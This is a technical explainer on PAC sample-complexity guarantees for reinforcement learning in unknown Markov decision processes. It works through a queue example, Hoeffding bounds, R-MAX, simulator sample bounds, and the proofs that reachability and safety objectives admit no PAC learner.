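# PAC guarantees for reinforcement learning in unknown Markov decision processes, and the hidden parameters they depend on

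## Background: learning to act when the probabilities are unknown

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, learns how to act by trying actions in an environment, observing the results and adjusting its choices. The outcome of an action is often random, and the learner does not know the probabilities. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee is a theorem that, after a bounded number of trials, the learner will with high probability have found a near-optimal way of acting. For some tasks, a user can compute the bound from known quantities, such as the number of states and the required accuracy. For others, such as reaching a target with no deadline, the bound also depends on unknown parameters of the environment, and much of the theory concerns which parameters those are and whether a learner can do without them.

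The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a starting state and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the learner reached that state.

### A four-state example

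*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses an MDP of the following shape (the state names and the value of p are illustrative). The states are *start*, *queue*, *goal* and *pit*. In *start* the learner can choose "gamble", which leads to *goal* or *pit* with probability 0.5 each, or "join", which always leads to *queue*. In *queue* the learner can only wait, and each step leads to *goal* with probability p = 0.01 and otherwise back to *queue*. *Goal* and *pit* have no exits.

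A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions, for example *start*, join, *queue*, wait, *queue*, wait, *goal*, and then *goal* forever. A policy is a rule for choosing each action, possibly at random, based on the run so far. It is memoryless if it uses only the current state. Only *start* offers a choice, so the example's only memoryless policies without randomness are to gamble there or to join.

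A policy and an MDP together determine the probability of every finite stretch of a run, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Under "join", the stretch *start*, *queue*, *queue*, *goal* has probability 1 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The value of a policy is its expected score over the runs it can produce, and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher value. The score depends on the objective.

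### Five objectives

Three objectives rest on a reward r(s, a), a number the learner collects at each step. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, set them out side by side. Writing r_t for the reward at step t:

- The fixed-length value is the expected total over N steps, E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_(N−1)].
- The discounted value is E[r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …], with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of an immediate one.
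- The long-run average value is the limit, as N grows, of the fixed-length value divided by N.

For a reachability objective, the user specifies a set of target states instead of a reward function. The value of a policy is the probability that a run ever visits one of these states, however late the visit. The fifth kind of objective is a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for conditions on infinite runs, and the value is the probability that the run satisfies the formula.

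The target is *goal*. Each step spent there earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. The two policies then compare as follows.

| Objective | Gamble | Join |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.74 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.999 | 499.5 | 908.1 |
| Fixed length, N = 10 | 4.5 | 0.35 |
| Fixed length, N = 1,000 | 499.5 | 899.0 |
| Long-run average | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reaching *goal* | 0.5 | 1 |

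Discounting by γ behaves much like a cut-off after 1/(1−γ) steps, which is why the numbers for "gamble" repeat. The discounted values are γ/(2(1−γ)) for "gamble" and pγ²/((1−γ)(1−γ(1−p))) for "join". Joining is better exactly when the user is patient enough that γ exceeds 1/(1+p), about 0.9901 here. So a user who wants discounting to favour the policy most likely to reach *goal* has to choose γ based on p, which the learner doesn't know.

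The last row does not depend on the size of p, as long as p is not zero. The chance of still waiting in the queue after n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so "join" reaches *goal* with probability 1. This takes 101 steps on average. With p = 0.0001, the probability would still be 1, but the average would be 10,001 steps.

Under "gamble", half the runs have a long-run average of 1 and half have 0, so no run has the average of 0.5 shown in the table. To avoid such cases, Belomestny and colleagues assume that every policy settles into a single long-run distribution over states. The example violates this assumption because a run can end up in either *goal* or *pit*. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, begin with a similar assumption and later relax it.

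### From a formula to a set of good states

LTL formulas are built from basic facts that are true or false in each state, such as "the robot is at A". They combine these facts using "not", "or", "next" and "until". These operators can also define F ("eventually") and G ("always"). The formula F *goal* is the reachability objective above. G F A ∧ G ¬B means that the robot visits A infinitely often and never enters B.

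Some of these tasks need memory. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe a robot that must travel from s to t and then return to s. Halfway between s and t, the right direction depends on whether the robot has already been to t, so no reward based only on the current state and action can express the task. An automaton can supply the memory. It has finitely many states of its own and moves between them according to the facts that hold in the current state of the MDP. Three automaton states are enough for the robot's task: t still to come, s still to come, and done. For conditions that never finish, such as visiting a state again and again, the usual choice is a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run that passes through accepting states infinitely often.

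The states of the product MDP are pairs (s, q) of an MDP state and an automaton state. The MDP state changes according to the probabilities P, and the automaton state changes according to the automaton's rule. The halfway point of the corridor now occurs once for each automaton state, so a memoryless policy can act differently in each copy. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) point out in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* that the learner can build the product as it goes, without knowing P, by taking a step in the environment, updating the automaton and recording the pair. A policy for the product can be used in the original MDP, with the automaton as its memory.

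Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every LTL formula, and automata that allow a free choice among several next states are unsuitable for MDPs, because a good choice may depend on chance events that have not happened yet. The usual remedy is an automaton that is deterministic from its first accepting transition on, with any earlier choices treated as extra actions for the learner. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a construction of this kind for which an optimal policy in the product yields an optimal policy in the original MDP.

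A run satisfies the condition by settling in a suitable end component, a region that it can stay in forever, so the remaining problem is one of reachability. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) recalls the two steps. The first finds the set X of all product states from which some policy satisfies the condition with probability 1, and the second maximises the probability of reaching X. The set X depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities, so graph algorithms can find it once the possible transitions are known. The numerical difficulty of an LTL task therefore lies in the second step, which is why so much of the theory concentrates on reachability.

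### Three kinds of access

The number of samples a learner needs depends on what it is allowed to sample. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade, 2003) ranks the main kinds of sampling access by strength.

The most generous form of access is a generative model, a simulator that takes any state and action the learner chooses and returns a next state drawn from P. The learner can sample the queue's transitions as often as needed. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), this effectively removes the need to explore and leaves only the statistical problem.

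With reset access, the learner must begin at the starting state and choose actions from there, but it can restart whenever it wishes. In Kakade's slightly more general version, a reset leads to a state drawn from some fixed distribution. In both versions, the learner can observe only the states it reaches. This restriction matters little in the example, because *queue* is one step from *start* and each visit yields about a hundred observations of waiting. But suppose even the best route to some state succeeds in only one run out of 1,000, and each success yields a single observation. Collecting 700 observations of that state then takes about 700,000 runs, compared with 700 calls to a generative model.

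The gap can be much wider. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) studies a generator of symbol sequences with one hidden path. The correct next symbol is slightly more likely than the others on the path, while all symbols are equally likely off it. A learner that may restart from any prefix can recover the path one position at a time by drawing several next symbols and keeping the most frequent. A learner that must start from the root each time gets useful samples only when it happens to follow the path again, so the number of queries it needs grows exponentially with the length. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the ability to return to a chosen earlier point a local simulator. It places this form of access between the generative model and plain resets, because the learner can return only to states it has already met.

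The hardest setting is one uninterrupted run, in which the learner passes through *start* only once. If it gambles and lands in *pit*, it can learn nothing about the queue from later actions. Even if it lands in *goal*, it has seen only one outcome of a gamble whose odds are unknown. No learner can therefore guarantee a good policy for *start*, and guarantees for this setting are more modest. For discounted rewards, the algorithm of Kearns and Singh halts in some state and outputs a policy that is near-optimal from that state onward, but this does not make up for anything the learner lost before reaching it.

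### How many samples fix a probability

Nearly all the sample sizes in this field grow out of one fact about coin tosses. Take an event with unknown probability p, such as "waiting in *queue* leads to *goal*", and observe n independent trials. Let p̂ be the fraction in which the event occurred. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a bad estimate:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ α) ≤ 2·exp(−2nα²).

To push the right-hand side down to a failure probability δ, solve for n:

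n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2α²).

For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05 this gives ln(40)/0.005 = 3.689/0.005, or 738 samples after rounding up. The count is much more sensitive to α than to δ. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 roughly doubles the count, to 1,521. Cutting α from 0.05 to 0.01 raises it to 18,445, because the count is proportional to 1/α².

The trials must be independent, but successive steps of a run are not. The learner can still pool all its observations of one state and action because of the Markov property. Each time the learner waits in *queue*, the outcome is a fresh draw from the same distribution, however it got there.

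A learner must also get many probabilities right at once. The usual method, which *What Are the Odds?* (2024) describes, is to split δ evenly over all transitions. The chance that at least one estimate fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, and so at most δ. With 1,000 transitions, each estimate gets δ/1,000, and the requirement for each state and action rises only from 738 samples to 2,120, because it grows logarithmically with the number of transitions.

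The bound is conservative because it holds for every value of p. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives the same guarantee with fewer samples. The textbook formula based on the normal distribution would require only about 385 samples in the worked case, but Budde and colleagues show that for many values of p, such intervals fail to contain p more often than they should.

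A second mistake is to recompute a Hoeffding interval after every batch and stop as soon as the result looks precise enough. Hoeffding's inequality holds for a sample size fixed in advance, and each extra check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value, so the overall failure probability can exceed δ. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, find this mistake in most earlier MDP algorithms that sample in rounds. A simple fix is to allow the i-th check a failure probability of δ/(i(i+1)), since these probabilities add up to δ. Kueffner and colleagues do better with intervals that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously, and their tool needs on average a fiftieth of the samples its predecessors need.

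The bound controls only the absolute error α, which is a serious limitation for reachability. If p were 0.0001, a learner that waited 738 times in the queue would see no exit in about 93 per cent of cases and would estimate p as 0. That estimate is well within 0.05 of the truth, but the policy "join" always reaches *goal* when p = 0.0001 and never reaches it when p = 0.

### What "unknown" means

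Jothimurugan et al. and Palasamudram et al. both state the usual RL assumption that the learner knows the states, the actions and the starting state, but not the transition function P. The learner can also observe its current state.

This leaves open whether the learner knows which transitions are possible. Kueffner and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge. In a white box, the learner knows all the transition probabilities. In a grey box, it knows only which of them are non-zero. In a black box, it knows neither. In the example, a grey-box learner knows that the queue's only exit leads to *goal*, so it can conclude without sampling that joining reaches *goal* with probability 1. A black-box learner has to find the exit by waiting, and until it sees one, it cannot tell a slow queue from a closed one. In the general problem, "unknown" means the black-box case, though the learner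 may have a list of states and actions.

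## What a PAC guarantee promises, and the case of discounted rewards

A policy is ε-optimal if its value is at most ε below the best possible value, V*. Learning theorems differ in which policies they compare with V* and when, and the term PAC refers to more than one kind of guarantee.

### Five kinds of guarantee

Kakade counts the mistakes a learner makes while acting forever in a single run. Step t is a mistake if the learner's current way of choosing actions has a value below V*(s_t) − ε from the current state s_t. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) calls a learner PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1−δ, the number of mistakes is at most some polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1−γ), where S and A now stand for the numbers of states and actions.

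This mistake bound does not limit when the mistakes happen or how bad they are. Each step is also judged from the learner's current state. In the queue example, a learner that gambles on its first step and lands in *pit* makes only one mistake, because no policy can earn anything from there, even though its total reward is 0. The user also cannot tell when the last mistake has happened, since a rare event may take the run into an unfamiliar region after a billion good steps.

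A stopping guarantee concerns one policy. The learner collects data for τ steps, stops and returns a policy π̂. Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann (2024), in *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge*, require that

Pr(τ < ∞ and π̂ is not ε-optimal from some state) ≤ δ.

A learner that never stops meets this condition trivially, so a useful theorem must also bound τ. The condition does not depend on the rewards earned before stopping, and it does not require the policy to improve afterwards. With ε = 1, for example, the learner may stop at a policy 0.9 below the optimum and never improve it.

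An anytime interval is computed from the data so far and, with probability at least 1−δ, contains the optimal value after every number of samples simultaneously. The user can therefore stop at any time, for example when the budget runs out, and the interval is still valid. Tuynman and colleagues construct such an interval for long-run average reward. It is valid however the learner chooses its actions, and its lower end is also a lower bound on the value of a policy the learner can return at that moment. Stopping once the interval is no wider than ε therefore gives a stopping guarantee. But a learner that samples the same state and action forever may never stop, because the interval can stay wide.

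Regret is the reward lost during learning. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) defines it for fixed-length episodes as R(T) = Δ_1 + … + Δ_T, where Δ_k is the gap between the optimal value and the value of the policy used in episode k. If R(T) grows like √T, the average loss per episode shrinks to 0. But the sum does not distinguish a few large losses from many small ones. Dann and colleagues note that in a medical application, an algorithm with optimal regret could still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment.

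Low expected regret and a finite mistake bound are incompatible. Suppose two slot machines pay out with probabilities 1/2 + ε and 1/2. A learner with a finite mistake bound for small gaps must, with high probability, eventually stop trying the worse machine. But the same data could have come from machines with probabilities 1/2 + ε and 1/2 + 2ε, in which case the learner would lose ε in every later round. To keep expected regret low in both cases, it has to keep trying the second machine forever, and in the first case each try is a mistake.

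Convergence in the limit means the learner's policies approach an optimal one as the data grow without bound. Strehl and colleagues point out that the early convergence proofs give no guarantees for a finite amount of experience. Conversely, a mistake bound for a single ε does not imply convergence, because the learner may stay ε/2 below the optimum in every episode. Low regret does not imply convergence either.

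Dann and colleagues propose a stronger notion, Uniform-PAC, which requires one mistake bound to hold for all ε > 0 simultaneously with probability at least 1−δ. If the bound has the usual order, 1/ε², it implies convergence and regret of order √T, both with that same probability. This is consistent with the slot-machine argument, which concerns expected regret, because the guarantee can fail with probability up to δ, and the learner may then lose a fixed amount per episode forever.

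### From low regret to a good policy

For fixed-length episodes, a learner with low regret can also provide a stopping guarantee. It runs for T episodes and returns one of its T policies, picked uniformly at random. The expected gap of this policy is R(T)/T, where R(T) is the regret over the T episodes. If R(T) ≤ C√T, then by Markov's inequality the probability of a gap above ε is at most C/(ε√T), which equals δ when T = C²/(ε²δ²).

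This conversion fails for long-run average reward. Regret in that setting is the difference between what the optimal average would have earned and the rewards collected so far, and early rewards can be a poor guide to a policy's long-run average. Tuynman and colleagues show this with two policies in an environment that moves slowly between two states. A run starts in state 1, moves to state 2 with probability p per step and returns with probability p′, whichever policy is in use. The "early" policy earns 1 per step in state 1 and nothing in state 2, and the "late" policy does the reverse.

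With p = 0.001 and p′ = 0.0005, the process spends two thirds of its time in state 2 in the long run, so the late policy averages 2/3 per step and the early policy 1/3. But over the first 1,000 steps, the early policy earns about 679 and the late policy about 321. The early policy's regret at this point, measured against the late policy's average of 2/3 per step, is about −12. The early policy stays ahead in total reward for roughly the first 2,600 steps, and this period grows without limit as p and p′ shrink. Therefore, no number of steps computed from S, A, ε and δ alone is enough to show that the early policy is worse in the long run.

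### Three roles of a hidden parameter

A hidden parameter may appear only in the bound on how much data is enough, in which case the learner runs without it. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) analyses such a method for average reward, with a sample bound that depends on the diameter. A user who does not know the diameter can run the method but cannot say in advance how accurate the result will be.

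Other algorithms need the parameter as an input. The original version of R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002, *R-max*) takes a mixing time. Tuynman and colleagues compare their algorithm with eight earlier average-reward algorithms, all of which need a mixing time or a bias span. An overestimate usually increases the number of samples needed, while an underestimate means the guarantee no longer holds.

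The parameter can also appear in the stopping rule, in which case the learner gathers data without it but needs it to decide when to stop. In the drifting environment, a learner given a lower bound of 0.0005 on p and p′ would not rely on averages over a few thousand steps. If the true values were a hundred times smaller, it would stop too early and return a policy with a false guarantee, and its data might show no sign of the error. With an anytime interval, the learner can decide from the data when to stop, and the parameter affects only how long that takes.

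### Why small errors stay small

For discounted rewards, none of these roles requires a hidden parameter, because a lemma bounds the error in value by the error in the transition probabilities times a factor that depends only on γ.

Suppose all rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, so every value lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Let P̂ denote the learner's estimates of the transition probabilities. Let d be the largest difference between the estimated and true probabilities of moving to a set of next states, over all states, actions and sets.

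Now fix a memoryless policy and let V and V̂ be its values under P and P̂. Write r(s), P(s, s′) and P̂(s, s′) for the reward and the probabilities under the policy's action in s. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s, s′) V(s′)

V̂(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P̂(s, s′) V̂(s′)

Subtracting the first line from the second and regrouping gives

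V̂(s) − V(s) = γ Σ [P̂(s, s′) − P(s, s′)] V̂(s′) + γ Σ P(s, s′) [V̂(s′) − V(s′)].

The first sum is the error made at this step. The estimates put at most d of the probability in the wrong place, and moving that much probability from the worst next state to the best changes the expected value by at most d/(1−γ). The second sum is an average of the same kind of error one step later. If e is the largest error in any state, then e ≤ γd/(1−γ) + γe, and so

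e ≤ γd/(1−γ)².

A learner can now treat the estimated model as the real one. The optimal policy's value in the estimated model is at most e below its value in the real model. The policy π̂ that is best in the estimated model has at least as high a value there, and its value in the real model is at most e lower. So π̂ is within 2e of the optimum.

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove a version for runs of N steps by changing the model one step at a time. They compare a process that uses P̂ for its first i steps and P afterwards with one that uses P̂ for i+1 steps. The two differ in a single random draw, after which at most N−i−1 of reward remains. Applied to total reward, the argument bounds the error from this change by d(N−i−1), and the total error from all N changes by dN(N−1)/2.

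The factors are 9,900 for γ = 0.99 and 4,950 for N = 100, and the user can compute both before collecting any data. Dann and colleagues turn this into a full learning guarantee for fixed-length tasks. With probability at least 1−δ, their algorithm makes on the order of SAN⁴/ε² mistakes when ε is small, up to logarithmic factors.

The lemma also covers transitions that the learner has never seen. Suppose the exit from the queue has probability p = 0.0001 and the learner estimates it as 0. Then d = 0.0001, and for γ = 0.99 the lemma limits the error in value to at most 0.99. The actual error for *queue* is 0.98, on a scale that runs up to 100. The same wrong estimate changes the computed probability of reaching *goal* from 1 to 0.

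### R-MAX: how a learner explores without a simulator

The lemma assumes good estimates for every state and action. A learner confined to a single run may be unable to get them, because some states are hard to reach. R-MAX collects estimates where they could matter and ignores the rest. Strehl and colleagues analyse the version for discounted rewards, which needs no mixing time. It calls a state-action pair known once the learner has tried it m times, for a threshold m computed from S, A, γ, ε and δ. The algorithm works as follows:

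1. Give every pair the value 1/(1−γ), the most that any policy could earn.
2. In each state, take the action with the highest current value, and record the reward and the next state.
3. When a pair reaches m visits, mark it as known and recompute the values, using the observed frequencies for known pairs and keeping 1/(1−γ) for all others.
4. Continue from step 2.

Step 3 recomputes the values by applying the value equation in repeated sweeps, using the best action in each state. Each sweep multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so for γ = 0.99, 691 sweeps reduce an error of 100 to less than 0.1. The algorithm recomputes the values at most SA times.

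In the queue example with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, suppose the learner returns to *start* from time to time. Gambling and joining both begin with a value of 100. Even *pit* looks worth 100 until the learner has tried every action there m times. Once the learner knows the gamble and both of its outcomes, the value of gambling drops to about 49.5. Joining still looks far better, so the learner keeps joining until it also knows how long the queue takes. The value of joining then settles near 49.3. The learner explores without a separate instruction to do so because it assigns inflated values to whatever it does not yet know.

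This exploration has to end, as a comparison with a fictitious MDP shows. The fictitious MDP matches the real one on all known pairs, but every unknown pair leads to a state that gives the maximum reward forever. The learner's policy is close to optimal in the fictitious MDP, where the optimal value is at least V* because the changes can only raise it. The two MDPs behave identically as long as a run meets only known pairs. So if the learner is unlikely to meet an unknown pair soon, its policy has almost the same value in the real MDP as in the fictitious one, and is therefore near-optimal. If the learner is likely to meet an unknown pair soon, it is likely to gain new information about the real MDP.

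Strehl and colleagues define "soon" as within the next ln(1/(ε(1−γ)))/(1−γ) steps, after which all future rewards together are worth at most ε. They define "unlikely" as having a probability below ε(1−γ)/2. If the agent is unlikely to meet an unknown pair soon, its current policy is 4ε-optimal. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the window is 461 steps and the threshold is 1 in 200. A step that is not 4ε-optimal therefore has at least a 1 in 200 chance of being followed by a visit to an unknown pair within 461 steps. At most mSA such visits can happen, and each accounts for roughly 200 × 461 ≈ 92,000 bad steps on average.

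By the small-error lemma, m must be of order S/(ε²(1−γ)⁴). Multiplying by the SA pairs and by the cost of each visit, and dropping logarithms, gives a mistake bound of order

S²A / (ε³(1−γ)⁶).

The factor S² comes from estimating a whole distribution over next states for each state-action pair. Delayed Q-learning, which Strehl and colleagues analyse alongside R-MAX, stores only one value per pair and has a bound of order SA/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸). By these formulas, R-MAX has the smaller bound when S is below 1/(ε(1−γ)²), which is 10,000 states for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. *A Hybrid PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Zehfroosh and Tanner, 2020) combines the two methods and obtains the smaller of the two bounds, though it uses an exponent of 8 on 1/(1−γ) for R-MAX as well. Neither bound is the best possible. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) gives upper and lower bounds on the number of mistakes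 that agree up to logarithmic factors.

R-MAX as described has no test for when learning is finished. Some state-action pairs may remain unknown forever because the learner can hardly reach them, and the learner cannot predict whether its next steps will bring reward or information. For MDPs, Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest bounding the probability of reaching the unknown pairs to determine when the learner's model is good enough.

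### How many samples a simulator must supply

With a generative model, the simplest method draws n samples for each state-action pair, estimates the transition probabilities and returns a policy that is optimal in the estimated MDP. Zurek and Chen prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, this policy is ε-optimal from every state if

n ≥ 37² · ln(16SA/δ) / ((1−γ)³ε²).

The total number of samples is therefore of order SA(1−γ)⁻³ε⁻² log(SA/δ). The theorem covers every ε up to 1/(1−γ), which is the full meaningful range. According to Zurek and Chen, a bound of the same form dates from 2013, but it held only for ε up to 1/√((1−γ)S). With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 states, that limit is about 0.3, while 1/(1−γ) is 100.

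The small-error lemma would give (1−γ)⁻⁴ instead of (1−γ)⁻³, because it allows the worst possible error at every step. The actual sampling error at a step is about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the next state's value. This error cannot be large at every step of a run, because the variances σ², suitably discounted, add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most 1/(1−γ)². Using this bound removes one factor of 1/(1−γ).

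A second difficulty is that the learner computes the value function V̂* from the same samples as the estimates P̂, so the usual inequalities for independent samples do not apply to their product. Bounding the error in the estimated probability of every set of next states avoids the problem, but then n grows with S. Earlier sharp proofs replaced V̂* with a grid of value functions that do not depend on the samples of the pair in question, but the size of the grid added a dependence on γ or ε to the logarithm. Zurek and Chen show that two such functions are enough, one on either side of V̂*.

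For S = 10, A = 4, γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(12,800) = 9.457, and

n = 1,369 × 9.457 × 1,000,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁰.

That is 13 billion samples per pair and 520 billion for all 40 pairs, which would take a simulator six days at a million samples per second. The resulting policy's value is within 1 of the optimum on a scale of 0 to 100.

The number is sufficient for every MDP of this size, including the hardest, and it does not predict what a particular MDP needs. Much of it is slack in the proof. The small-error lemma gives a comparison. It needs d ≤ (1−γ)²ε/(2γ), which is 0.00005 here. There are 1,022 sets of next states to control for each of the 40 pairs (2¹⁰ minus the empty set and the full set), and Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this accuracy for all of them with

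n ≥ ln(40 × 1,022/0.05) / (2d²) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁹.

So the elementary argument proves that a fifth of the 13 billion is enough. The sharp theorem gives a smaller bound when the effective horizon is longer or there are more states.

Zurek and Chen also prove a lower bound. For S ≥ 2, A ≥ 3 and γ ≥ 1/2, they construct (S−1)(A−1) MDPs that are hard to tell apart. A method that comes within ε/27 of the optimum on each of them, with probability at least 1−δ, needs at least

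SA · ln(SA/(8δ)) / (96(1−γ)³ε²)

samples in total. This applies for δ up to 1/4 and ε up to half of 1/(1−γ). To get the bound for an accuracy of 1, set ε = 27 in the formula. The table shows the resulting numbers of samples per pair, for A = 4, δ = 0.05 and an accuracy of 1 throughout.

| States | γ | Small-error lemma: enough | Zurek and Chen: enough | Zurek and Chen: necessary in the worst case |
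|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 2.7 × 10⁹ | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 66 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 2.7 × 10¹³ | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 66,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.9 × 10¹⁰ | 132 |

The upper and lower bounds match in how they grow with S, A, γ, ε and δ, but their constants differ by a factor of about 200 million in the first row. The theorem therefore establishes how sample complexity grows as the task gets harder, but leaves its value for a given task very uncertain.

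The match also holds only for nonadaptive sampling, where the number of samples for each pair does not depend on the outcomes. An adaptive learner could stop sampling an action once it looks clearly bad. The best lower bound that Zurek and Chen list for adaptive learners contains log(1/δ) in place of log(SA/δ), so adaptive sampling might still reduce the logarithmic factor by that much.

### The cost of discounting

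The sample size depends on γ, which the user picks, so a user could apply these theorems to any task by adding a discount factor. The guarantee then holds for the discounted task. In the queue example with p = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, gambling is worth 49.5 and joining is worth 49.25. A learner with ε = 1 may return either policy, although only joining is sure to reach *goal*. Using more samples and a smaller ε makes this worse, because the learner can then find that gambling has the higher discounted value.

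The threshold γ must exceed to reverse this order depends on the unknown p. The drifting environment has a similar threshold. At γ = 0.99, the early policy is worth about 91 and the late one about 9. The late policy is worth more only when γ exceeds 0.9995.

A formula gives a safe discount factor for long-run average reward, but it depends on a hidden parameter. An algorithm that Tuynman and colleagues use as a building block sets γ = 1 − ε/(12H), where H is an upper bound on the bias span. For ε = 0.1, this gives γ ≈ 0.9992 if H is 10 and γ ≈ 0.999992 if H is 1,000.

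## Why no such guarantee exists for reaching a target or staying safe forever

Discounting makes a policy's value insensitive to very rare transitions. Without discounting, one rare transition can determine whether a policy is perfect or worthless, and no number of samples fixed in advance guarantees that the learner will see that transition.

### An exit too rare to notice

A two-state MDP is enough to show the problem. The states are *safe* and *out*, and the objective is to stay in *safe* forever, written G *safe* in LTL. In *safe*, the learner chooses between "left" and "right". One action always keeps the learner in *safe*. The other moves it to *out* with probability p and otherwise keeps it in *safe*, and *out* has no exit. The learner does not know which action is which. Littman, Topcu and colleagues used an early example of this kind in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications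 via GLTL* (2017), and Perez and colleagues give the two-state form.

Always taking the harmless action has value 1, while always taking the risky one has value 0 for every p above zero, because the chance of still being in *safe* after n steps is (1−p)ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows.

The only evidence that separates the two actions is the exit itself. The chance that n tries of the risky action all miss it is also (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

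n ≥ ln δ / ln(1−p).

The middle column of the table shows this number for δ = 0.05.

| p | Tries needed to see the exit | Minimum for any learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 2,302 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,995,731 | 2,302,584 |

For small p, the middle column is about 3/p. A learner that knew p could try "left" that many times and call it safe if nothing happened. The last column is slightly lower because a learner that has seen no exit can still guess, and half of such guesses are right. That column uses the bound ln(2δ)/ln(1−p), which *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves for a reachability task. In that task, one action leads to a target with probability p, the other leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the learner stays put. The same argument gives the bound for the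 safety task.

Both columns grow without limit as p shrinks, while the numbers of states and actions stay at two.

### The argument step by step

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no PAC algorithm exists for safety objectives. The two-state example illustrates their reasoning.

1. Suppose some function of S, A, ε and δ bounds the number of samples. For S = 2, A = 2, ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.05 it gives a fixed number N, say one million.
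2. The unknown p can be as small as we like. With p = 10⁻⁷, a million tries of the risky action all stay in *safe* with probability 0.905.
3. If nothing happens, the data look the same whether "left" or "right" is the risky action. The learner must therefore choose its policy in the same way in both cases.
4. No policy is within 0.4 of the optimum in both cases. An infinite sequence of choices contains at least one of the two actions infinitely often, and if that action is the risky one, the run leaves *safe* with probability 1. So the policy's values in the two cases add up to at most 1, while the optimum is 1 in each.
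5. In at least one case, then, the learner's choice is wrong at least half the time when nothing happens. Its failure probability there is at least 0.45, far above the permitted 0.05.

The same argument works for any function N, however fast it grows. Randomised policies do not help either, because the best compromise is to toss a coin once and keep to the chosen action forever, which has value 0.5 in both cases. Nor does a generative model help, since the learner is already in the only state where anything is uncertain.

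Alur and colleagues state their theorem for mistake bounds. Suppose a learner outputs at most N bad policies with high probability. In an uneventful run, each of its first 2N+1 policies is bad in at least one of the two cases, so at least N+1 of them are bad in the same case.

The result also covers long-run average reward. If every step in *safe* earns 1 and every step in *out* earns 0, the long-run average equals the probability of staying safe forever.

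### Why small errors no longer stay small

The value of always taking the risky action is 1 when p = 0 and 0 for every other p. An error of one billionth in the estimate of p can therefore make the computed value wrong by 1, the largest error possible. For reachability, the value jumps from 0 to 1 instead, as in the queue example.

The small-error lemma for discounted rewards breaks down at one identifiable step. It bounds the largest error e by the new error at the current step plus γ times the error one step later. For a probability of staying safe, values lie between 0 and 1 and nothing is discounted, so the inequality becomes

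e ≤ d + e.

This is true for every e, so it does not bound e. With discounting, we could solve for e because the second e was multiplied by γ.

Alur and colleagues call an objective robust if an optimal policy for a sufficiently accurate model is always near-optimal in the real MDP. Discounted reward is robust, but safety is not. For every accuracy d > 0, they give a model within d of the real MDP whose optimal policies all have value 0 in the real MDP, where the best policy has value 1.

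Littman and colleagues note that the difficulty arises only at the boundary, where one action has exactly zero probability of leaving *safe*. If both actions have a positive chance of leaving, every policy has value 0 and all are equally good. The choice matters at the boundary, but a learner cannot use a finite sample to distinguish zero from a small enough positive probability.

### Which formulas are learnable

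Some LTL formulas do not have this problem. For example, the first two steps of a run are enough to check "the robot is at A now and at the next step." Yang and colleagues call a formula finitary if there is a fixed number H such that the first H steps of any run settle whether it satisfies the formula. "Reach *goal* within 100 steps" is finitary. F *goal* and G *safe* are not, because a run that has not yet reached *goal* may still reach it, and a run that has been safe so far may still become unsafe.

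Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable in all MDPs if and only if it is finitary. Alur and colleagues show that a learner cannot succeed on the whole class of safety objectives. The first result is sharper because it establishes whether each individual formula is learnable.

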